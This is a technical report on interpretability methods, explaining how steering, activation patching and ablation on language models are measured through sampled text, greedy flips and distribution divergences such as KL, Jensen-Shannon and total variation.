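# Measuring the effects of internal interventions on language models beyond sampled text

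## What does a language model put out, and what is an intervention on its internals?

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. Researchers often change some of the numbers inside a model while it runs, leave everything else alone, and compare the outcome with an ordinary run. Some do this to find the parts of the model that matter for a particular answer, and others to push the output towards a tone or behaviour without retraining the model. Both need to measure how much the change did, and they usually look at the text the model goes on to write. But text is a fairly coarse product of the computation, and two finer kinds of measurement work directly on the long list of probabilities that the model computes.

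### One pass through the model

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens (words, parts of words or single characters) and replaces each with a number. In an example from *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), "cat" becomes token 1777. The full set of tokens is the model's vocabulary, which has on the order of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens according to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026). The model then looks up each input token's vector, a list of numbers it learned in training. In Llama 2-7B-Chat, the open Meta model that Braun studied, each vector has 4,096 numbers.

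These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in that model. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, each layer has two parts: attention, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward network, which processes each position by itself. Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Each computes an update and adds it on, so every position carries a running total from the bottom of the stack to the top. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), the stream $h$ after layer $\ell$ is

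$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}.$$

The numbers in these intermediate vectors are the model's activations. They change with the input, whereas the weights, the numbers set in training, stay the same. Each layer adds its update to the stream, and a researcher can add a vector from outside in the same way. Elhage and colleagues point out that whatever is added stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

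At the top of the stack the model normalizes the final vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector $u_v$ for each token $v$ in the vocabulary. The result is one raw score per token, the logit. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

$$z_v = \langle h, u_v \rangle, \qquad p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{w} e^{z_w}}.$$

The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the sum makes the scores add up to one. The resulting probabilities are the next-token distribution.

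Suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that a model has a vocabulary of only three tokens, and that after "The Eiffel Tower is in" it computes these logits:

| Next token | Logit | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 4 | 0.844 | −0.17 |
| Rome | 2 | 0.114 | −2.17 |
| London | 1 | 0.042 | −3.17 |

A model's output probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that adding 1 to every logit leaves the output unchanged, because the extra factor cancels in the softmax. Since the probabilities must sum to 1, one token's probability can't change without changing others. Raising only the logit of "Rome" lowers the probabilities of "Paris" and "London", even though their logits stay the same.

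### Log-probabilities, log-odds and nats

The last column of the table is the natural logarithm of the probability. Taking logarithms in the softmax formula gives

$$\log p(v) = z_v - \log \sum_{w} e^{z_w},$$

and the subtracted term is the same for every token (4.17 in the example). So a logit is a log-probability up to a shared constant.

That constant cancels when we compare two tokens. The log-odds of "Paris" against "Rome" is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, which equals the difference of their logits, 4 − 2 = 2. "Paris" is therefore $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable as "Rome" (0.844 / 0.114 ≈ 7.4). The log-odds of "Paris" against all other tokens combined is log(0.844 / 0.156), or about 1.69.

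The unit of all these quantities is the nat. A difference of one nat means a factor of $e \approx 2.72$ between two probabilities, and a difference of 0.1 nats means a factor of about 1.11. (With logarithms to base 2 the unit would be the bit, which is 0.69 nats.)

Logarithms are practical for text longer than one token because the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum. A two-token answer whose tokens have probabilities 0.5 and 0.2 has probability 0.1, and its log-probability is −0.69 − 1.61 = −2.30 nats.

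The same change in nats can change a token's probability by very different amounts. Heimersheim and Nanda remark that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. For example, adding two nats of log-odds raises a token's probability from 50% to 88%, but from 0.2% to only about 1.5%.

### How text comes out of the distribution

The network supplies a distribution over tokens, and picking one token from it is a separate decision with its own rules. For this reason, Aboulalaâ warns against the common phrase that a model predicts the next best word. Once a decoding rule has picked a token, the program appends it to the input and runs the model again.

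Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it involves no chance and would write "Paris" every time in the example. Because it maximizes probability one token at a time, the resulting text may not be the most probable text overall.

Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to its probability. Aboulalaâ pictures a line of length one, cut into pieces as long as the tokens are probable, and a dart thrown at it blindly. "Paris" owns 84% of the line, but the dart lands on "Rome" about one time in nine. A temperature $T$ changes the lengths of the pieces before the throw by dividing every logit by $T$:

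$$p_T(v) = \frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_{w} e^{z_w/T}}.$$

The probability of "Paris" rises to 0.98 at $T = 0.5$ and falls to 0.63 at $T = 2$. As $T$ falls towards zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding.

A weakness of plain sampling is that it sometimes draws from the tail of the distribution, the tens of thousands of tokens that each have a tiny probability. If these tokens hold 3% of the total probability, as Aboulalaâ supposes, a 500-token text is almost certain to include at least one, and everything after it has to continue from that odd choice. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) showed that plain sampling from GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, gave incoherent text, while searching for the most probable continuation gave text that repeated itself in loops.

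The usual remedy is to cut off the tail of the distribution before sampling. Top-k keeps the $k$ most probable tokens. Top-p, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, so the set is small when a few tokens hold most of the probability and large when it is spread over many. Both methods then rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to one. In the example, top-p with $p = 0.9$ keeps "Paris" and "Rome", at 0.88 and 0.12, and "London" can no longer appear. The log-odds between "Paris" and "Rome" is still 2 because rescaling multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, whereas temperature divides the log-odds by $T$.

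These settings vary from system to system. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, found default temperatures of 0.6 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 0.8 in the program llama.cpp, and 1.0 in OpenAI's and Anthropic's developer documentation. When La Rosa raised the temperature from 0.7 to 1.3 on thirteen open models, six lost between 17 and 38 percentage points of accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, mostly because their output reached the length limit or never stated an answer. The weights and questions stayed the same, so judging an intervention by the sampled text means judging the model and the decoding rule together.

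### Three interventions

An intervention is a deliberate change to a model's activations during a run that leaves its weights unchanged. The model processes the same input twice, once without the change (the baseline run) and once with it (the intervened run). In the intervened run, every layer after the altered point computes its result from the altered values.

**Adding a steering vector.** *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) computes a steering vector by running a model on the single word "Love" and again on "Hate", recording the residual stream at one chosen layer each time, and subtracting the "Hate" recording from the "Love" recording. It then multiplies the vector by a strength coefficient and adds it to the residual stream at that layer while the model processes a new prompt, "I hate you because". The model continued "you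 are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen" without the vector and "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever" with it.

A direction computed from one pair of words is noisy, so later methods average over many pairs. Braun used 250 multiple-choice questions for each behaviour, such as whether the model would prefer 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week. Braun ran each question once with the short-sighted answer filled in and once with the patient one, then averaged the differences in activations to get a vector $s$. Steering replaces an activation $a$ with $a + \lambda s$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength and a negative value reverses the direction.

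The effect of the addition on the output depends on where it happens. If we ignore normalization, adding a vector $s$ after the last layer adds $\langle s, u_v \rangle$ to the logit of each token $v$. Adding it earlier also changes what the remaining layers compute, so no such simple formula holds.

**Activation patching.** Here the new value comes from another run of the same model. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs:

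1. In the clean run the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run it processes "The Colosseum is in", and the researcher records the output, which should favour "Rome".
3. In the patched run it processes "The Colosseum is in" again, but the researcher overwrites one component's activation, say the output of one attention head (one of the parallel units that make up attention), with the value from the clean run.

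If "Paris" is more probable in the third run than in the second, the patched component carries information about which landmark the sentence names. Repeating the third run for each component shows which ones carry that information. In this report's terms, the corrupted run is the baseline and the patched run is the intervened run. The clean run only supplies the activation.

The prompts and the direction of copying both determine what the experiment tests. The two sentences have the same language and grammar, and a place name should follow both, so patching between them can show only the effects of what differs. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest that patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would instead find where the model represents the language. Copying clean activations into the corrupted run tests whether a component is enough to restore the answer. Copying corrupted activations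 into the clean run tests whether the answer depends on that component, so a component can pass one test and fail the other.

**Ablation**, the bluntest of the three interventions, removes a component's contribution. In zero ablation, a researcher might run "The Eiffel Tower is in" with one attention head's output set to zero and check whether "Paris" becomes less likely. Mean ablation instead replaces the output with its average over many texts. Heimersheim and Nanda consider this slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning for an activation. They object more broadly that ablation removes everything the activation carried at once, such as that the sentence is English, that it states a location, and that the landmark is the Eiffel Tower. Losing any of these could lower the probability of "Paris".

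### Readouts

Both runs now have an output, and something has to turn the pair into a statement about the size of the effect. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write this in general form. Let $f(x)$ be the model's output on input $x$, and let $f(x \mid \text{do}(a = \tilde a))$ be its output when the researcher sets activation $a$ to the value $\tilde a$. Then the effect is

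$$\text{effect} = \text{diff}\big(f(x),\; f(x \mid \text{do}(a = \tilde a))\big).$$

The function diff is the readout, and the intervention does not dictate which one to use. Three kinds are in common use:

- **Generated text.** The researcher lets the model write in both runs and compares the results, by reading them, by counting words or by checking whether the final answer changed.
- **Full-vocabulary divergence.** The researcher takes the two next-token distributions at the same position and computes a single number for how far apart they are over all tokens. The usual choice is the KL divergence, an average log ratio of the two distributions' probabilities.
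- **Candidate scoring.** The researcher fixes a few possible answers in advance, feeds each one to the model token by token (teacher forcing), and reads off how probable the model makes it in each run.

If an intervention raises the logit of "Rome" from 2 to 3.5 in the three-token example, the probabilities become 0.60 for "Paris", 0.37 for "Rome" and 0.03 for "London". Greedy decoding produces "Paris" with or without the intervention, so its output does not show the change. The KL divergence from the baseline distribution to the intervened one is 0.16 nats. The margin of "Paris" over "Rome", which candidate scoring measures, falls from 2 nats to 0.5.

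Studies often apply more than one readout to the same intervention. Turner and colleagues built a steering vector for the topic of weddings and tried it on GPT-2-XL. At the best layer, over 90% of the steered texts contained a wedding-related word, against about 2% without steering. They also fed the model around 500,000 tokens of existing web documents and recorded each token's log-probability with and without the vector. The tokens whose log-probability rose most on average were mainly about weddings, which is some evidence that the vector acts on the topic rather than only producing a few suitable words. Researchers can also use a divergence to set the strength of an intervention. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares steering directions only after scaling each to produce the same average KL divergence on neutral sentences.

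Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, used two readouts to study models that reason through six hidden steps, passing vectors from one step to the next instead of writing their reasoning out. First they set one step's vector to zero and counted how often the final answer changed. This flip rate reached 0.1 to 0.2 or more for several models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and mostly stayed below 0.1 on commonsense questions. The flip rate measures only the effect on the final answer, so to see which later steps a disturbance reached, they altered one step, fed in the correct answer token by token at each later step, and averaged the KL divergence between the baseline and intervened distributions. The influence often skipped intermediate steps in the hidden-step models, whereas in models trained to write their reasoning out it passed mostly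 from each step to the next.

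## Why can the generated text stay the same when the model has changed?

Suppose a researcher asks a model a yes-or-no question and records the probabilities of the first token of the reply, once in a baseline run and once with an intervention:

| First token | Baseline run | Intervened run |
|---|---|---|
| "no" | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| "yes" | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| all other tokens together | 0.08 | 0.08 |

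The other tokens are openings such as "I" or "Well", each with a probability of at most 0.01. The intervention made "yes" four times as probable and raised its log-odds relative to "no" by 1.46 nats, from −3.81 to −2.35. Someone who reads only the replies can easily miss this change, for reasons that depend on how the researcher generates text from the distribution and derives a result from it.

### Greedy decoding keeps only the winner

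Under greedy decoding, both replies begin with "no" because it is the most probable first token in both runs. To change the text, the intervention would have had to raise the log-probability of "yes" by 3.81 nats relative to that of "no".

*Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) states as a lemma that the greedy token can't change if its logit lead over the runner-up exceeds the range of the logit changes (the largest change minus the smallest). In the worst case, the leader gets the smallest change and the runner-up gets the largest, which narrows the lead by exactly the range. In the example, the lead of 3.81 exceeds the range of 1.46, so the greedy token stays the same.

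*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes greedy decoding as rounding. In its example, the model's probability of answering a true-or-false question correctly is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 across questions. At temperature zero, a question scores 1 if that probability is above 1/2 and 0 if it is below, so the variance triples from 1/12 for the probabilities to 1/4 for the scores. If the probabilities instead lie between 1/3 and 1, rounding also changes the average, from 2/3 to 3/4. Rounding can likewise hide or exaggerate the effect of an intervention. An intervention that raises the probability from 0.55 to 0.95 leaves the score at 1, while one that raises it from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the score from 0 to 1.

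### What a changed answer proves

A change in the greedy answer is still informative, and Faizan and Alharthi (2026) prove how informative in *ProvenAI*. To test whether a document influenced an answer, they remove it from the material the model reads before answering, so they intervene on the input rather than on activations. They wanted to measure the influence as a KL divergence, but the software that ran their model did not expose token probabilities, so they compared the answers generated with and without the document instead. Their proposition states when this substitute can be trusted.

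It assumes that the baseline run is confident. At every step before the two greedy texts part, the baseline gives its top token a probability of at least $1-\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is below one half. If the texts do part, then at the first differing token the baseline distribution $p$ and the altered distribution $p'$ satisfy

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, p') \ge 2\left(\tfrac{1}{2}-\varepsilon\right)^2.$$

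To prove this, let $w$ be the baseline's top token, which has probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. In the altered run, another token is at least as probable as $w$, so $w$ has probability at most one half and has lost at least $\tfrac{1}{2}-\varepsilon$. By Pinsker's inequality, the KL divergence is at least twice the square of the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any set of tokens. That difference is at least as large as the loss on $w$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, as in the running example, a changed answer would imply a divergence of at least 0.32 nats.

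The confidence assumption affects only the size of this number. Two distributions with different top tokens are different, so their divergence is positive even without this assumption, but it can then be arbitrarily close to zero.

The generated text can stay the same even when the model's token probabilities change. If a token falls from 0.8 to 0.6 while its only rival rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the KL divergence is 0.092 nats, but greedy decoding still picks the first token. (Faizan and Alharthi give 0.092 for a fall from 0.9 to 0.6, where the correct value is 0.226.) Even if "No" dropped from 0.90 to 0.10, a divergence of at least 1.76 nats, it could remain the most likely token, provided the lost probability was spread over thousands of other tokens. Faizan and Alharthi therefore warn that their label "low influence" does not guarantee that a document had no effect.

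A sharper version of the bound comes from work on speculative decoding, a way to speed up generation in which a small model drafts tokens and a large model checks them. In the greedy form, a drafted token survives only if it is also the large model's top token. Sharma (2026), in *When Is a Draft Accepted?*, works out how small the divergence between the two models can be when their top tokens differ. The same mathematics holds for a baseline and an intervened run. If the baseline's two most probable tokens have probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the smallest divergence that can end the leader's lead is

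$$p_1 \log\frac{2p_1}{p_1+p_2} + p_2\log\frac{2p_2}{p_1+p_2}.$$

The smallest change that makes the two tokens equally likely sets both to their average probability and leaves every other token's probability unchanged. For the running example's baseline, the formula gives 0.54 nats for this change. The intervention moved the distribution by 0.034 nats, about a sixteenth of that.

The smallest divergence that can change the greedy token never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, and it shrinks quickly as the probabilities of the top two tokens get closer. When these are 0.51 and 0.49, a divergence of 0.0002 nats is enough. The greedy answer's sensitivity to an intervention therefore varies by a factor of thousands between prompts.

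### Truncation removes the tokens that moved

Switching to sampling does not necessarily reveal the change. In both runs, "no" has a probability of at least 0.8, so top-p sampling with $p = 0.8$ excludes every other first token. Every reply therefore begins with "no", however many the researcher draws.

At $p = 0.85$, the baseline still keeps only "no". In the intervened run, the probability of "no" is 0.84, just below the threshold, so the set also includes "yes", with a rescaled probability of 0.087. The researcher sees "yes" rise from 0% to about 9% of replies, although the model's own probability for it rose only from 2% to 8%. The sampled replies therefore exaggerate an effect that a slightly lower $p$ would have hidden.

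*The Truncation Blind Spot* (Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) ran five open models on human-written fiction, news and encyclopedia articles and measured how often the writer's next token fell outside the set that a decoding rule would keep. Top-k with $k = 10$ excluded 18% of the tokens, while $k = 50$ and top-p with $p = 0.9$ each excluded about 8%. The writer's token ranked first or second at most positions, but the average rank was between 50 and 155 because writers occasionally chose words that ranked far lower. An intervention that raises a word from rank 400 to rank 60 changes the distribution considerably, but a sampler that keeps only the top 50 tokens will still never produce that word.

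Garcés Arias and colleagues also point out that software libraries can apply truncation by default, so a researcher who sets only the temperature may be truncating without knowing it. In their test, rules that drop every token below a fixed minimum probability did better, excluding about 4% of tokens in human-written text at the most permissive setting. They also tried a minimum of 0.0009, which would keep "yes" in both runs of the running example.

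### A rare answer needs many samples

Without truncation, the change does show up in sampled replies, but the researcher needs many of them to see it. If the researcher draws ten replies from each of the two runs, there is a 35% chance that none of the twenty starts with "yes".

The number of replies needed follows from a standard formula for comparing two proportions, which the online calculator of Select Statistics uses:

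$$n = (z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two probabilities of "yes", and $n$ is the number of replies per condition. The two $z$ values depend on the acceptable risks of error. The usual choices are a 5% significance level, which means a false alarm in one experiment out of twenty when nothing has changed, and 80% power, which means a change of the stated size is detected in four experiments out of five. These give $z$ values of 1.96 and 0.84, and the square of their sum is 7.84.

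For the running example the fraction is 0.0932 / 0.0036, or about 26, so the researcher needs about 200 replies per condition. Around 4 of the baseline replies and 16 of the intervened ones would then begin with "yes". (The formula relies on a normal approximation, which is rough for counts this small.)

Smaller probabilities require many more replies. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) asked a model whether they had injected a concept into its activations, and in one condition they measured a rise in "yes" answers from 0.2% to 0.3%. The difference is a tenth of a percentage point, its square is one in a million, and the formula gives about 39,000 replies per condition, with roughly 78 and 117 "yes" answers. Detecting a doubling from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000 would take about 2.4 million replies per condition.

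If an event is much rarer than one in $n$, then $n$ samples will almost always miss it, and the estimate is zero whether the true probability is $10^{-10}$ or $10^{-20}$. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) describes this problem for sampled inputs, and the same statistics apply to sampled replies. Such events can still matter because, as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes, large-scale use can make them certain to happen eventually.

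Lowering the temperature makes rare answers even rarer. At temperature 1, the baseline produces "no" 45 times as often as "yes". Halving the temperature squares this ratio, raising it to about 2,000.

Repeated sampling can also reveal a change that a single greedy reply hides. In twenty sampled replies, the chance of at least one "yes" is 33% in the baseline run and 81% in the intervened run. *Leak@k* (2025) applies this idea to unlearning, which means retraining a model to try to make it forget certain content. Most tests of unlearning use greedy decoding, but content that seems gone in those tests can reappear with repeated sampling. Unlearning changes the weights, so it isn't an intervention in the sense used here, but the measurement error is the same.

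Sampling estimates a probability that the model has already computed. Miller recommends scoring single-token answers by their next-token probabilities, because this eliminates sampling noise. In the running example, one forward pass per run gives the probabilities 0.02 and 0.08.

### The judge or parser

Researchers usually reduce each reply to a label before counting results. The scoring program in *ProvenAI* removes citation marks, converts the text to lower case, and judges answers to yes-or-no questions by how they begin. Under a rule like this, "No." and "No, though the evidence is mixed" count as the same answer. If an intervention makes a model more hesitant without reversing its verdict, the labels stay the same even though the text changes.

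Parsing errors can also look like changes in the model's answers. Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, asked a model to pick numbers and used a program to extract the chosen number from each reply. In one round of twelve prompts, three replies reached the length limit before the model gave its choice, and the program still extracted a number from the explanatory text in two of them. In another reply that was cut off before the answer, the model had repeated an endpoint of the allowed range, and the program extracted that as the choice. Huang and Liu caught these errors, but in a study that missed them, an intervention that only made replies longer could appear to change the model's answers.

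### Seventy shifts and one new answer

The same study's main results show how far probabilities and generated text can diverge. Huang and Liu asked Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, for a number between 1 and 30. Every number in the range is a correct answer, so the task isolates the model's preference. They scored all thirty candidates in each run and checked some of the results against generated replies.

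The intervention added a tiny fixed amount to the activation of a single neuron in a late feed-forward network, at the last position before the answer. Two neurons, in layers 29 and 34, were tested separately, each with a positive and a negative dose. The prediction, recorded before the test, was that a positive dose at the first neuron would raise the log-odds of 17 against 23, a positive dose at the second would lower them, and negative doses would do the reverse. With eighteen wordings of the request, this made 72 doses. Changes of 0.05 nats or less counted as unresolved.

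Of the 72 doses, 70 moved the log-odds as predicted and the other two were unresolved. The average change ranged from 0.3 to 0.65 nats, depending on the neuron and the set of prompts. Huang and Liu had used twelve of the wordings to help choose the neurons, so the six newer wordings are a fairer test. On those, 22 of 24 doses moved the log-odds as predicted.

They also tested one randomly drawn control neuron per layer, scaling its dose so that it added a vector as long as the chosen neuron's to the residual stream. The control in layer 29 had roughly a tenth of the chosen neuron's effect, but it too met the prediction on 20 of its 36 doses. So for that layer, the size of the effect is better evidence than its direction that the chosen neuron is special.

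Only one of the 72 doses changed which number was most probable, because the most probable number usually had a large lead. Across the eighteen wordings, the median gap between 17 and 15 was 19.8 nats, and a shift of half a nat is too small to close a gap of that size.

A later test reworded the prompt as "Select a single integer from 1 through 30, inclusive." The model answers 17, writing the digit 1 first, and the main candidates for the second digit are 7 and 5. A dose 5% larger than before lowered the log-odds of 7 against 5 from 10.93 to 10.57. This was a clear effect, but 7 remained far more likely than 5, and the answer stayed 17 in every condition tested.

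The exception was "Pick one integer in the inclusive interval [1, 30]." Here 17 had a probability of 0.596 and 15 had 0.404, a gap of 0.39 nats. The original dose brought them to 0.492 and 0.507, and the reply changed from 17 to 15. At the 5% larger dose, the log-odds of 7 against 5 fell by 0.44 nats on this prompt and 0.36 on the other. These shifts were similar, but the starting gap on the other prompt was almost 11 nats. The prompts also differ in wording and in the text the model writes before the number, so the comparison does not prove that the starting gap alone made the difference. Huang and Liu picked this prompt because its answer changed, so the result shows that such a change can happen but not how often it does.

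The greedy text was the same in both runs up to and including the digit 1, so a researcher who compared only the first token would have found no change. Huang and Liu stopped intervening before the model processed that digit, but the activations stored from the earlier position still differed, and the text diverged at the next token.

This dose also counts among the seventy successes. It raised the log-odds of 17 against 23 by 0.40 nats, because the probability of 23 fell by a larger proportion than that of 17. But 23 had a probability of less than one in a million, and the relevant alternative to 17 was 15. So a log-odds shift in the predicted direction does not guarantee that the favoured answer becomes more probable.

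### Near a tie, text magnifies

The dose that changed the answer from 17 to 15 moved the distribution over the thirty numbers by about 0.022 nats. By Sharma's formula, ending 17's lead required a shift of at least 0.019 nats. When the prompt was worded "Give me a whole number from 1 through 30.", the same dose moved the distribution by 0.021 nats, but 23 remained the most probable number. The intervention in the running example moved its distribution by more than either of these, 0.034 nats, and did not change the greedy text. Generated text can therefore understate a shift, and when the top candidates are nearly tied, it can also make a tiny shift look like a reversal.

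When Huang and Liu increased the dose in small steps, the probabilities of 17 and 15 changed gradually. The reply was 17 at every step up to seven-eighths of the full dose, and 15 at the full dose and above. From the text alone, the neuron appears to have no effect and then suddenly to determine the answer.

Even without an intervention, rounding can change which token a model picks when the top two logits are almost equal. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) compares greedy replies from the same model run at different numerical precisions, so that only the rounding differs. The replies diverged at such near-ties. One changed token often altered the rest of the reply. On 24 of 59 prompts the two replies had different lengths, in one case by 236 tokens. A baseline run and an intervened run therefore need the same precision and software, or rounding will cause some of the changed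 answers.

Near-ties between the most likely tokens also tend to cluster in certain kinds of prompt. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* reports that one kernel (a low-level routine for the model's arithmetic) agreed with the reference version on more than 98% of prompts overall but changed the greedy token on more than 20% of the prompts in one subset.

Flip rates are hard to compare because they depend on how far ahead the leading answer was before the intervention. An intervention that reduces this lead by 0.4 nats on every prompt changes the answer only where the lead was smaller than that. Its flip rate will be near zero on questions the model answers confidently and high on questions where the top two answers are nearly tied, even though the lead shrinks by the same amount on both.

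## How is a change in the whole next-token distribution measured?

In the yes-or-no example, the intervention lowered the probability of "no" from 0.90 to 0.84, raised that of "yes" from 0.02 to 0.08, and did not change any other token's probability. A full next-token distribution contains perhaps 100,000 probabilities, and researchers usually want a single number for how far apart two distributions are. Several formulas give such a number, and their results can differ a lot for the same change.

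### KL divergence in both directions

Let $p$ be the baseline distribution and $q$ the intervened one. The KL divergence from $p$ to $q$ is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}.$$

Each token contributes the log ratio of its two probabilities, multiplied by its probability in the baseline run. Tokens whose probability stays the same contribute nothing, so the example has two terms:

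$$0.90\log\frac{0.90}{0.84} + 0.02\log\frac{0.02}{0.08} = 0.062 - 0.028 = 0.034 \text{ nats}.$$

The term for "yes" is negative because its probability rose. But the sum is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

The KL divergence of 0.034 nats measures how quickly someone given first tokens from the baseline run could work out which run produced them. Each "no" shifts the log-odds by 0.069 nats towards the baseline, and each "yes" shifts them by 1.386 nats towards the intervened run. The average shift is 0.034 nats per token towards the baseline, so the average evidence reaches odds of 20 to 1 (3.0 nats) after about 87 tokens.

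Swapping the two distributions gives a different number:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = 0.84\log\frac{0.84}{0.90} + 0.08\log\frac{0.08}{0.02} = 0.053 \text{ nats}.$$

It is larger because "yes", the token whose probability changed by the largest factor, now has a weight of 0.08 instead of 0.02.

The two directions differ much more when a token is nearly impossible in one of the runs. Suppose a steering vector raises a token's probability from one in a billion to 0.05 and scales all the others down in proportion. With the baseline first, the KL divergence is 0.051 nats, and it would be practically the same if the token had started at one in a million. The baseline gives that token almost no weight, so the divergence comes almost entirely from the other tokens losing 5% of their probability. With the intervened run first, the divergence is 0.84 nats, or 0.49 if the token started at one in a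 million.

Putting the baseline first is therefore better for measuring how much of the model's normal output an intervention has disturbed, while putting the intervened run first is better for measuring how unlikely the new output is under the baseline.

### Two measures with an upper limit

KL divergence has no upper limit. Suppose an intervention lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.02 to one in a million, and "no" gains the difference. The divergence, with the baseline as the first argument, is 0.18 nats. If the probability of "yes" falls to one in a trillion instead, the divergence is 0.45 nats, although no realistic number of sampled replies could distinguish the two cases. If the probability fell to exactly zero, the divergence would be infinite.

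Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing each distribution with the average of the two:

$$D_{\text{JS}}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q).$$

The average $m(v)$ is at least half of $p(v)$ and half of $q(v)$, so no log ratio can exceed log 2, and neither can the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It is 0.0070 nats whether the probability of "yes" is one in a million or one in a trillion. Swapping $p$ and $q$ does not change it.

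Yan, Wu and Le (2026) chose it for this reason in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, which studies how film recommendations change when a user's messages hint at a demographic group. The first token of a particular film title can be quite likely after such a hint and almost impossible without it, and a few such tokens can make a KL divergence arbitrarily large.

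Total variation is simpler still. It is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability:

$$\text{TV}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_v |p(v)-q(v)|.$$

In the example, "no" lost 0.06 and "yes" gained 0.06, so the total variation is 0.06. This is the amount of probability that moved, and also the most that the probability of any set of tokens can have changed. The intervention therefore made any property of the first token at most 6 percentage points more or less common. Total variation ignores proportions, so a rise from 0.02 to 0.08 counts the same as a rise from 0.42 to 0.48.

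| Measure | Running example | Upper limit | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL, baseline first | 0.034 nats | none | disturbance of the model's normal output |
| KL, intervened run first | 0.053 nats | none | new output that the baseline makes unlikely |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.010 nats | 0.69 nats | tokens that are nearly impossible in one run |
| Total variation | 0.06 | 1 | a statement in percentage points |

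None of the four measures is much use for detecting a change in a rare token's probability. If a token's probability rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, its log-odds rise by 6.9 nats, but the KL divergence is at most 0.006 nats in either direction and the total variation is 0.001. A researcher interested in one rare answer has to score that answer directly.

### How the divergence grows with the strength of the intervention

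For small interventions there is a formula for the KL divergence, and it explains why small doses can look like no effect at all. Suppose the intervention changes the logit of each token $v$ by $\delta_v$. Putting the new logits through the softmax gives

$$\log q(v) = \log p(v) + \delta_v - \log\sum_w p(w)e^{\delta_w},$$

and substituting this into the definition of KL divergence gives

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{\delta}\big] - \mathbb{E}_p[\delta],$$

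where $\mathbb{E}_p$ is the average over tokens with the baseline's probabilities as weights. When the $\delta_v$ are small, the first term is approximately the mean of $\delta$ plus half its variance. The means cancel, which leaves

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\text{Var}_p(\delta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top F\,\delta, \qquad F = \text{diag}(p) - pp^\top.$$

$F$ is the softmax Fisher matrix. Adding the same amount to every logit gives a variance of zero, as it should, because it doesn't change the probabilities.

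The last step goes back from the logits to the activation. If a researcher adds $\alpha v$ to an activation, where $v$ is now a direction and $\alpha$ its strength, the logits change by roughly $\alpha J v$. The matrix $J$, the Jacobian, holds the rate at which each logit responds to each number in the activation. This gives the approximation that Shafran and Geva (2026) derive in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*:

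$$D_{\text{KL}} \approx \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\, v^\top J^\top F J v.$$

Doubling a small strength quadruples the divergence. Shrinking the logit changes in the running example shows how good the approximation is:

| Fraction of the original logit changes | Rise in log-odds of "yes" against "no" | KL divergence | Approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.46 | 0.034 | 0.021 |
| 1/2 | 0.73 | 0.0066 | 0.0052 |
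| 1/10 | 0.15 | 0.00022 | 0.00021 |

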